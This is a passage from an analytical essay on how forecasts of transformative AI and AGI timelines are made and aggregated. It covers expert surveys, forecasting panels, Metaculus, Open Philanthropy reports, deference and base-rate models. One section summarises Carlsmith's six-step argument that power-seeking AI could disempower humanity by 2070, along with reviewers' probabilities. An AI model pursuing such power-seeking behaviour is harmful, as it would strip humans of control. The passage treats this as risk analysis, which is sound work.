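A larger gap may come from who is invited. AI Impacts finds people through their publications, so it is likely to miss company researchers who no longer publish, and their views may differ from those of academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more skeptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. Company staff see unreleased models but also have a financial interest in rapid progress, so it isn't obvious which group to trust more.

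### How three numbers become a date

No respondent gives the survey's date directly. Each one gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The surveyors fit a curve to each person's three pairs and then average the curves:

combined probability by year t = average of all respondents' fitted probabilities by year t

The median date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Noor, an invented respondent, answers in 2023. She gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 100. She thinks it will probably come by the 2040s, but that the wait could be very long if the current approach fails.

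The surveyors use a gamma curve, which starts at zero in the present and rises toward 100%. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of Noor's points exactly but usually not all three. The fitting procedure looks for the curve with the smallest sum of squared differences from her probabilities. For Noor, the best curve passes through her first two points and gives more than 99.99% by 2123, which leaves almost none of the 10% chance she gave to HLMI taking over a century. That curve misses her third answer by 10 percentage points, but one that matched it would miss her earlier answers by more.

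In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalyzed the 2023 survey data and found that the fitted curves were an extremely poor fit for more than 15% of the responses he examined. One person had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match all three points in each response, the combined forecast barely changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

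The way of averaging matters much more. Add two other invented respondents to Noor:

| Fitted probability of HLMI | By 2033 | By 2073 |
|---|---|---|
| Noor | 10% | 99% |
| An optimist | 70% | 100% |
| A skeptic | 0% | 15% |
| **Mean** | 27% | 71% |
| **Median** | 10% | 99% |

AI Impacts uses the mean, so the optimist raises the early probability and the skeptic lowers the late one. With the median, only Noor's answers count, and the group seems much surer of the timing. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he checked. He preferred the median but had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement. The mean has a clear interpretation as the probability for someone who adopts the view of a randomly chosen respondent, so it seems better for a reader who can't tell which experts are right.

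Surveyors can't simply average the years because some people answered "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years. When respondents gave the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation, the mean answer was about 784,000 years and the median was 70.

Another method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives more weight to extreme views. If two experts say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean hardly changes, but the geometric result falls to 1.0%. The geometric method doesn't work when anyone answers exactly 0% or 100%, as many respondents did. Adamczewski estimates that the ordinary mean gives roughly the result the geometric method would give if nobody could answer below 10% or above 90%.

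His reanalysis shows how much these choices can matter together:

| Version of the 2023 result | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labor, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions combined, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's calculation puts the median for full automation in 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The 2843 date is due to the large minority who consider full automation unlikely even in the distant future.

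A single combined date also hides how much the experts disagree. In Adamczewski's combined version, the middle half of respondents gave between a 1% and a 60% chance of full automation by 2048. The narrow band around the average curve in the published graph shows how precisely the survey measured the average, but some readers may mistake it for the range of opinion.

### How the wording moves the date

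Half the respondents gave a year for each fixed probability of HLMI, as Noor did. The other half estimated how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts assigned people to the two groups at random, so both should produce about the same curve.

Respondents gave dates twice as far away when they were asked for probabilities instead of years. Half were asked in how many years HLMI would have a 50% chance, and their median answer was 20. The other half were asked for the chance of HLMI within a given number of years, and their median answer was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. Similarly, the first group put a 10% chance 5 years away, and the second put it 10 years away. After fitting and averaging, the medians for the two groups were 17 and 34 years away, or about 2040 and 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight,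 which produces the published date of 2047.

This effect didn't cause the drop since 2022, because even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the 2022 survey's combined answer of 37 years.

Forecasts differ even more between questions about *tasks* (HLMI) and *occupations* (full automation of labor). An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that met the HLMI standard should already meet the standard for full automation of labor, or come close. Yet the published medians are 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labor, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years.

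Here, too, the questions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have had similar beliefs about AI. But for nearly the same event, one group's answers imply a chance of about 50% by around 2050, and the other's about 20%. If researchers had a settled view of when machines will outperform people, a change of wording couldn't move it by 69 years. At least one of the dates must be far from what respondents would say after considering both questions together, and the survey can't show which. A larger sample wouldn't help, because an error caused by the question affects everyone who answers it.

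Grace and colleagues agree that the gap is surprising and say they don't know the cause. They suggest several possibilities:

- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". To explain most of the gap, respondents would have to expect disruptions that delay AI by decades.
- People who answered about full automation first dated four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named one that would be among the last to go. Thinking about real jobs may have made them more cautious. If so, the HLMI date is the less considered of the two.
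- Occupations may have made people think of physical work. But when respondents named a job that would be among the last, the most common category was computing and mathematics, followed by science.
- Some may have ignored the instructions and given the date when employers would actually *adopt* the machines. In that case, 2116 isn't a forecast of when AI becomes buildable.

Sarma and colleagues make the gap between the forecasts for HLMI and for the automation of every job look less strange than it is. They describe HLMI as machines doing most professions as well as a typical human, and someone could reasonably expect decades between that and full automation. But that description is the weaker standard from Müller and Bostrom's older survey, and the respondents who gave the 2047 date for HLMI had read a stricter definition.

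The surveyors accept that these effects give reason to doubt the accuracy of their forecasts. They keep asking every version of each question to keep the effects visible, and they recommend using the results alongside hardware trends, economic analysis and the views of skilled forecasters. AI Impacts adds that policymakers have to rely on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

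That is a good reason to consult the survey, but not to quote 2047 alone, as people mostly do. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for either milestone, and six of those gave only the HLMI date. He recommends treating the two questions as versions of one, which puts the median in 2073. This stops people from choosing the date they like, but 2073 is another compromise between conflicting answers.

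### A panel that forecasts its own opinion

Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks the same people new questions every month, so its organizers can see how individuals change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute recruits AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters for the panel, and also surveys the general public.

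In the spring 2026 forecast discussed earlier, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with 2050 as the median year if they do. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. These dates are far later than the AI Futures Project's, partly because the panel's test covers every kind of desk work, not just AI research.

The test is also hard to pass. An AI that outperformed 90th-percentile professionals in every desk occupation except patent law would fail. A model that a company used only internally would also fail, however capable, because the system must be commercially available. Most of the panelists must also agree that a system has passed. Each of these conditions can make the panel's date later than the date when AGI becomes buildable.

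Panelists may have different tests in mind. A footnote in the institute's summary describes the milestone as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That standard requires more skill than the 90th percentile but covers fewer tasks.

Asking about the panel's opinion lets a vote settle whether AGI has arrived. This helps because the definition leaves plenty to argue about, such as which tasks are economically useful. But panelists must then predict how other people will apply the definition years from now. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 and thinks colleagues will take five years to admit it should answer 2045.

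The same design led to the reporting error about "rapid" progress that titotal objected to and the organizers corrected. The experts' average answer about the panel's future vote was 23%. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the first results, reported this as the average expert's probability of a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cancer cures. The 23% could mean that everyone expected about a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid", or that everyone saw a 23% chance of a unanimous vote for it. The corrected wording can't show which the experts had in mind.

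The AGI question avoids this problem because its answer is itself the probability that more than half the panel will agree. This is a real probability, but it is still about the panel's opinion.

In the same wave, panelists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which is comparable to the rise of humans. Transformative AI, which would have an effect like the industrial revolution's, would probably fall around level 8 or 9.

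The experts therefore gave a 35% chance to level 9 or above by 2040, but their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. It seems odd that AI would be more likely to rival agriculture in its effects than to match good professionals at desk work, especially since economic effects usually come after the capability. AI could change the world without passing the panel's strict test, which may explain part of the gap. The institute also reports means for the impact question and medians for the AGI question, and a minority with very high probabilities raises a mean without affecting a median. The two results may therefore be more consistent than they look, but they still give noticeably different impressions of the panel's view of transformative AI.

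The panel's opinions are changing. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the impact question in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, a change in the panel's membership can't explain the rise.

### Forecasting platforms

Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus and change it at any time, and the platform combines the forecasts into a community prediction. In February 2026, the community's median for AGI was 2033, about 17 years before the LEAP experts' conditional median.

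The two groups are forecasting different things. Metaculus' main AGI question requires a single system to pass a long Turing test against expert judges, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and score highly on a broad set of exam questions and on programming problems. Assembling the car requires robotics, which LEAP's definition leaves out. But the question doesn't require the system to do anyone's job, and AI already handles similar exams and programming problems well. Some of the 17-year gap therefore comes from the test, and some from who chooses to forecast on Metaculus, where people with a strong interest in AI are probably overrepresented.

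Metaculus has an advantage over a one-time survey because it scores forecasters under rules that reward them for stating their true probabilities. This works well for a question that resolves next month. But someone who expects AGI in 2060 may wait decades for a final score, so they have little reason to spend an afternoon on the forecast or to update it later. Copying the community prediction takes a few seconds and carries little risk. A large number of forecasters can therefore add very little independent information while making the median look better supported than it is.

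## Rely on published work instead of building a new estimate

Many people who need a date for transformative AI, such as ministry officials planning a research budget or philosophers assessing the dangers of AI, lack the skill to estimate it themselves. The date is only one of many inputs to their work, so they use what specialists have published, as most people do for sea levels and drug doses. Often their arguments don't need a precise date. After reviewing published forecasts, Convergence Analysis concluded only that short timelines are plausible enough to deserve real weight in planning, which would be true whether the median was 2033 or 2045.

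### Carlsmith's 65%

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined a six-step argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The first step is that by then it will be "possible and financially feasible" to build what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that model is good enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. The first step concerns only whether such systems can be built, and a separate step covers the incentives to build them.

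Carlsmith put the premise at "something like 65%" and said he wouldn't spend much time on it. He drew partly on research by his employer, Open Philanthropy, including Cotra's report and others by David Roodman and Tom Davidson, which reason from economic history and base rates. He also listed three data points:

- Cotra's model gave transformative AI more than a 65% chance by 2070.
- Metaculus, in April 2021, gave a 54% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and a median of 2038 for the first publicly known AGI.
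- AI researchers, in a survey published in 2017, gave HLMI a median chance of more than 30% or more than 50% by 2066, depending on the form of the question. For full automation of labor, they gave 3% or 10%.

Carlsmith found the survey answers too inconsistent to deserve much weight. His own figure is close to Cotra's, although he didn't say how he combined the sources. He could imagine going somewhat lower, but thought anything below about 10% would be "weirdly confident".

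None of these forecasts is about APS systems. An AI could outperform the best scientists and hackers without being able to do every human job, so APS systems might arrive before HLMI. But AI might also transform the economy without planning strategically, so APS systems could arrive after transformative AI. Anyone who uses these forecasts to estimate when APS systems will arrive has to adjust for such differences, and Carlsmith left that adjustment to the reader.

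For his conclusion, the exact figure matters less than one might expect. He multiplied the probabilities of the six steps:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

If the first step were certain, the result would be 7.9%, and if its probability were 10%, the result would be 0.8%. So a borrowed figure that is too low changes the result little, while one that is far too high could overstate the risk several times over. This calculation keeps the other steps fixed, though a later date would also leave more time to make AI safe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) is even vaguer about the date, replacing 2070 with "the not-too-distant future" in the first step, which it lists as a precondition.

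### What the reviewers objected to

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft and give their own probability for each step. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains twelve of the reviews, some of which Carlsmith added later. The reviewers included philosophers, AI safety researchers, a software engineer and a computer scientist.

| Reviewer | APS systems buildable by 2070 | Main comment on timing |
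|---|---|---|
| David Wallace | 10% | Expected them later |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | Expected them later |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | Expected them later |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | – |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | – |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | Wanted more discussion |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | – |
| David Thorstad | 75% | – |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | Had a median of 2030 |
| Nate Soares | 85% | Expected them sooner |
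| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | Thought demand for machine learning might slow |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Over 99%, or possibly over 0.99% | – |

Without the ambiguous last answer, the median is 65%, the same as Carlsmith's estimate. This is weak confirmation, because the reviewers had read his estimate before giving their own.

Some reviewers disagreed with the 65% estimate. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, wrote that it "seems too high" and gave the fullest reason. He thought APS systems were substantially less likely by 2070 than human-level AI in general, because long-range strategic planning is much harder than, for example, using language as well as a person. Garfinkel, answering the same questionnaire, gave 30% without explaining why his estimate was lower.

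Others thought the number needed more support. Nanda and Aschenbrenner both wanted more discussion of timelines, though Nanda agreed with 65%. Aschenbrenner also asked what Carlsmith expected the AI landscape to look like before APS systems arrived. Garfinkel accurately summarized the main justification as expert opinion plus the reports by Cotra and Davidson, so little of the argument was Carlsmith's own.

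I think the complaint about missing support would be weaker if Carlsmith had only repeated a number from his sources for a milestone they had forecast.

 He also needed a step from their milestones to his, and Aschenbrenner's objection was aimed at exactly that step.

### Two attempts to combine the literature

Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines* (2021), put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He based this on several reports, most of them from Open Philanthropy, which he then co-led:

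| Source | By 2036 | Around mid-century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 20% | 50% by 2060 | 70% |
| Cotra's model | Over 10% | 50% by 2055 | 80% |
| Davidson's base-rate model | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |
| Karnofsky's conclusion | Over 10% | 50% by 2060 | About 67% |

He gave no formula for combining them. His figures are close to the survey and Cotra's model, and he used the base-rate model mainly to argue that transformative AI this century wouldn't be very surprising.

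Karnofsky expected readers to ask why experts didn't broadly agree with his forecast if it was right. He answered that forecasting transformative AI has no field of experts. It draws on AI, neuroscience, economics and history, and is more like forecasting an election than like political science. He didn't want to rely on AI researchers alone, which he compared to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. No expert consensus supported or contradicted his probabilities.

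He gave three reasons to act anyway. Transformative AI might arrive before a mature field exists. Publishing the claim is a good way to attract people who can refute it. And people who ignore every idea without a robust consensus will never be early to recognize an important one. These are good reasons to take the possibility seriously and to fund people to study it, but they aren't evidence that a 50% chance by 2060 is more accurate than 30% or 70%.

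Karnofsky also pointed out that outside experts had reviewed most of the reports. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* confirmed this for all but two of them and found his probabilities reasonable given the reports. But such a check can show only that he summarized his sources fairly. Machine learning researchers had reviewed Cotra's report, but its estimate of algorithmic progress turned out to be far too low.

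In 2023 Epoch AI published a literature review in which eight staff members divided weight among five models according to how likely they thought each model's assumptions were to be essentially right. They separately divided weight among five judgment-based forecasts according to how well calibrated they thought each forecaster was.

| Forecast | Chance by 2050 | Median | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
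| Cotra's 2020 model | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Davidson's base-rate model | 11% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Model of past shifts in economic growth | 8% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Model counting past AI insights | 8% | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| Model of copying a human brain in software | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| **Models combined** | 27% | 2089 | |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 60% | 2043 | 0.40 |
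| Metaculus | 63% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 60% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 44% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts' 2022 survey | 40% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| **Judgments combined** | 57% | 2045 | |

The combined medians are 44 years apart. Epoch AI suggested that forecasters were using information or reasoning that none of the models included, probably about recent progress in machine learning.

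Weighting published models still requires judgment. Two staff members reading the same literature gave Cotra's model weights of 0.83 and 0.14. Applied to the same five models, the first person's weights give about a 41% chance of transformative AI by 2050, and the second person's give about 16%.

A review can also change the forecasts it collects. To make the forecasts comparable, Epoch AI fitted a curve to Karnofsky's figures for 2060 and 2100 and ignored the one for 2036. The curve implies a 24% chance of transformative AI by 2030, though he had said only "more than 10%" by 2036. Epoch AI warned that the curve would miss important parts of his view, but someone who takes the number from the table may leave out that warning.

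### Five reports, one model

Suppose an adviser thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2045, then reads five reports that all predict it will. She considers each report twice as likely to appear if the prediction is right. If the reports are independent, together they multiply her odds by 2⁵, or 32. Her odds rise from 1:4 to 8:1, a probability of 89%.

She then finds that all five reports took their date from the same model. They count as one piece of evidence, so her odds should only double to 1:2, a probability of 33%. If each author also checked the model a little, and each check multiplies her odds by 1.1, the total factor is 2 × 1.1⁵, or about 3.2. Her probability is then 45%, still far below 89%.

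Five estimates also relied on Cotra's 2020 model. Carlsmith cited it for his 65%, and Karnofsky for his 50% by 2060. Cotra used it for her personal forecast of 2040, Davidson took its compute requirement for his 2023 model, and Epoch AI gave it half the weight in its average of models. Each added something of its own, but when John Crox showed that algorithms had improved much faster than Cotra assumed, all five lost some of their support at once.

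Epoch AI avoided part of the problem by averaging models and judgments separately. But Cotra and Karnofsky together have 29% of the weight in the average of judgments, and both relied on Cotra's model.

In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues treated the shift toward earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and compute models as stronger evidence because the methods are "independent". The methods work differently, but the people using them follow the same news and read one another's work. If ChatGPT's release moved all three, the shifts are reactions to the same event and shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence. Sarma and colleagues also found that the field lacks independent validation of its influential models and draws on a narrow set of methods, which is hard to reconcile with counting the shift several times.

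The review isn't fully independent either. Cotra and Kokotajlo were among those who gave feedback on it. Researchers directed, checked and revised the text, but language models drafted most of it, and those models presumably learned about AI timelines from much the same literature.

### Old answers in new reports

The RAND review also shows how a forecast can look newer than it is. Its summary gives 2047 as the median date for HLMI, from what it calls the most recent large-scale expert survey, and cites a journal article from October 2025. But the researchers surveyed gave their answers in October 2023, so their opinions were more than two years old when the review came out.

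By METR's estimates, the leading model's time horizon had grown about 180-fold in that time. The review compares the survey's date of 2047 with dates in the 2030s from prediction markets and compute models. Some of that gap may come from the survey's age rather than from differences between AI researchers and other forecasters.

Sarma and colleagues had no newer results to use, because AI Impacts hadn't yet released its next survey. But they could have stated when the survey was answered beside the 2047 figure, so that readers could take the age of the answers into account.

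Individual forecasts go out of date too. In 2021, Aschenbrenner gave APS systems a 25% chance by 2070. Three years later, he published a book-length argument that AGI was imminent, as Kannegieter (2024) describes in *AI Timelines and National Security*. APS systems and AGI are different milestones, but anyone still citing his 25% as a skeptical view in 2024 would have misrepresented him. In a 2023 discussion titled *AI Timelines*, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gave a median of 40 years, or about 2063, for AI that could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* later gave his median for the full automation of remote work as 2045.

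In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate of the risk from 5% to more than 10%. Even certainty about the date would have raised it only to 7.9%, so he must have revised other steps too. *AI probability trees*, a summary of his argument, still lists all six original probabilities, with a note that he no longer fully endorses them.

One remedy is to decide in advance what would make a published forecast obsolete. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider long timelines once AI can complete several-week software projects on its own or has substantially automated more than half of AI research. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, AI would reach two-week projects, or about 80 hours of work, in under six months, though with only a 50% success rate.

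### Deferring to people who deferred

Sam Clarke (2022) worried in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* that people were treating one another's dates as independent when everything they knew came from the same ten or so people. This would make them too confident and lead groups who talked mostly among themselves to converge on a date without good reason.

In a comment on Clarke's post, Evan Gaensbauer recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told Gaensbauer that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. Some of those people had heard it from others, and the claim traced back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the dozen people had added nothing to his opinion.

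This can happen even when everyone reasons sensibly. Suppose people announce in turn whether they expect AGI before 2040, and each has private evidence that points the right way two times in three. If the first two say yes and the third person's evidence points to no, the third will still say yes, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after that will also say yes, whatever their own evidence. If the first two disagree, their evidence cancels out and the process restarts with the next two. The group settles on the wrong answer about one time in five, however many people join. If 101 people instead voted on their private evidence alone, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

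*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports a survey of 91 users of two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Respondents named the three sources they deferred to most on AI timelines. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each named at least twice as often as any other source. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views rest on similar assumptions or arguments.

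The survey supports Clarke's worry that a few people have a lot of influence, at least on these forums in October 2022. It doesn't show a cascade, because Clarke didn't ask how the people named had formed their own views. Respondents volunteered, and they decided for themselves how much thought made a view their own. One commenter suspected that some claimed an independent view because it sounds better. Clarke thought deference was probably more common than the results suggest, since some of the people named less often may defer to those named most often.

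### Two numbers instead of one

An amateur's own model may add little to published forecasts. Suppose an amateur's date is typically off by 30 years and a specialist's by 10. If their errors are independent, the best weighted average gives the amateur's estimate a weight of only 10% and reduces the typical error from 10 years to 9.5. That improvement would hardly justify months of one person's work. More expertise also doesn't guarantee agreement. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the question by 2023, and their median forecasts for when remote jobs would be automated were 13, 4 and 40 years away, respectively.

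The average of a hundred amateur estimates with independent errors would do better, typically missing by only 3 years. In practice, the amateurs would take their chip prices, growth rates and time horizons from the same few sources, so averaging would not remove any errors in those inputs. Checking an input that everyone else has copied, as Crox did with the growth rates, is often more useful than building another model.

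People who rely on others' forecasts can at least say so. Clarke suggests saying something like "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines", or explaining that a date came from spending half an hour with Cotra's model and entering one's own inputs. People who have also formed their own view can give two numbers, one based on their own reasoning and one that also accounts for other people's opinions. Others can then combine the first numbers without counting anyone's opinion twice, while the second is the better guide for that person's own decisions. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* came close to this by giving a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated in under five years, and adding that deferring to other experts didn't make the estimate much later.

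The two numbers are hard to separate. Another commenter on Clarke's 2022 post, Emrik, pointed out that people who think an argument persuaded them may really be trusting the person who made it, and that they may have heard only the arguments their friends found convincing. Someone who has read Cotra's report can't easily work out what date they would have chosen without it.

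## Reason from base rates, economic history and markets

A forecaster who can't tell whether the arguments about AI are sound or only persuasive can set them aside and ask how often comparable things happen. This avoids relying on detailed stories about new technology, which are easy to believe and often wrong. In 1970, someone who had seen aviation go from biplanes to a Moon landing within fifty years could have written a convincing account of holidays in orbit by 2000. Each added detail makes such a story more vivid but less likely, because one more thing has to come true.

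Many people feel that forecasts of transformative AI need especially strong arguments. *Forecasting transformative AI*, an essay on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, calls this a reasonable first reaction but ultimately rejects it. A base rate is a numerical estimate of how likely transformative AI is, made before looking at the details of AI.

### Seventy years of failed attempts

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956, the year researchers founded the field of AI at Dartmouth. Once a year, this person learns how many people work on AI, how much compute they use and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost.

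In the simplest version, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The forecaster's estimate of that chance before any research has happened is the *first-trial probability*, f. Every failure lowers the estimate a little, and after n failures the chance for the next year is 1 ÷ (1/f + n). Multiplying the chances of failure over the next k years cancels almost every term and leaves

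chance of no success in the next k trials = (1/f − 1 + n) ÷ (1/f − 1 + n + k)

From 1956 to 2026 there were 70 failures. With f = 1/300, the chance of ten more failures is 369 ÷ 379, or 97.4%, so AGI has about a 2.6% chance of arriving by 2036. With f = 1/100, the chance of ten more is 169 ÷ 179, or 94.4%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 5.6%.

With f = 1/300, the 70 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. Someone who starts with that f gives AGI even odds of taking more than 299 years, so 70 years without it is no surprise. The long history of failed attempts is therefore a weak argument for a very low probability, which has to come mostly from a low f. The failures are stronger evidence against high values of f. Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula for this kind of problem, sets f at 1/2. In 2020 it would have given AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2036,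 but in 1956 it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years of research.

Davidson chose f by comparing AGI with four other groups of achievements:

| Comparison | Suggested f | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
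| High-impact technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The first row draws on 11 successful projects, which took a median of 75 years. The cautious figure is much lower, partly because a list of successes leaves out the failures. Davidson considered all four arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle.

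### Counting effort instead of years

Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020. Davidson also tried counting a trial for each 1% increase in either total researcher-years or the compute of the largest training run. When these inputs grow unusually fast, more trials fit into a year. If the next ten years contained as many trials as 30 ordinary years, the calculation with f = 1/300 would give AGI a probability of 30 ÷ 399, or 7.5%, instead of 2.6%. Fast growth in the past also means more failures so far, which lowers the probability, but the extra failures matter less when f is small.

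Davidson's estimates for AGI by 2036, made from the standpoint of 2020, were:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson averaged over these versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and got the figures that Karnofsky used. They were an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. He added that anyone who could rule out AGI before the end of 2025 should lower the 8% to 4.6%.

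Compute has since grown much faster than he assumed. In his cautious case, the largest training run in 2036 would cost $100 million and use about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, after a hundredfold fall in the price of computation. GPT-6 Astra's training run, estimated at 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, passed that level ten years early. Counting from GPT-3, AI developers have used up about four-fifths of the compute trials that his central case allowed until 2036, without producing AGI that meets his test. Those failures slightly lower the estimated chance of success per trial, but if compute keeps growing at this pace, the coming decade will contain far more trials than he expected.

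A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's explanation of the report, called the method "useless", saying that the idea of a first trial makes no sense. Research does build on itself, and nobody could have produced AGI in 1957. Davidson tested a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. It gave much lower chances of AGI in the early years, but after a few decades it agreed with the simple model to within a factor of two. The agreement depends on not knowing how many steps remain. So the method seems defensible for someone who knows as little as the person in isolation, but much less so for anyone who can see how far AI has come.

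### Growth that feeds on itself

Forecasts can also start from economic history. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over that period, the world economy tended to take less time to double as it grew, whereas under exponential growth the doubling time would have stayed constant.

In Roodman's fitted model, the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold. Each rise therefore takes half as long as the one before, so output reaches infinity on a finite date, as the superexponential time-horizon curve does in the models behind *AI 2027*. Roodman added random shocks to allow for events such as plagues and wars, and output still reached infinity, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either way.

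He took the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model stops being accurate at some point before then. He concluded that if the long-run pattern continues, some kind of economic explosion will follow, most plausibly through AI.

That "if" depends on a feedback loop in which more output supports more people and more research, these produce new ideas, and the ideas raise output again. But Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. A likely reason is that people began having fewer children as they got richer, so extra output stopped producing extra people.

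AI could close the loop again if extra output paid for more AI researchers. But the extrapolation is nearly useless for predicting when transformative AI will become buildable, because the model assumes that the loop is already working. The forecaster is trying to find out whether and when AI will restore it.

The model's recent errors are large. Even when fitted to data up to 2019, it gave a median forecast of 7% growth for 2020, while leading economies had been growing at about 2%. Forcing the model to start from 2% moves its median date for 30% annual growth from 2043 to about 2110. Starting from 3.5%, roughly the world average over the previous two decades, gives about 2075.

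An older extrapolation of this kind reached its predicted date in November 2026. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over two millennia and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. The exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. But the curve was a serious attempt, and it matched the real population until the 1990s, according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. Population growth had already peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and has since halved as families got smaller, which the curve did not predict despite fitting two thousand years of data well.

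### What interest rates would reveal

Investors lose money when they misjudge the future, so market prices might contain a better forecast than any survey. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract money.

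A standard formula in economics gives the size of the effect:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + (a × growth of consumption)

The parameter *a* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1%, there is no extinction risk and *a* = 1, the real rate is 3% when growth is 2% and 31% when growth is 30%.

In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets are badly underestimating it.

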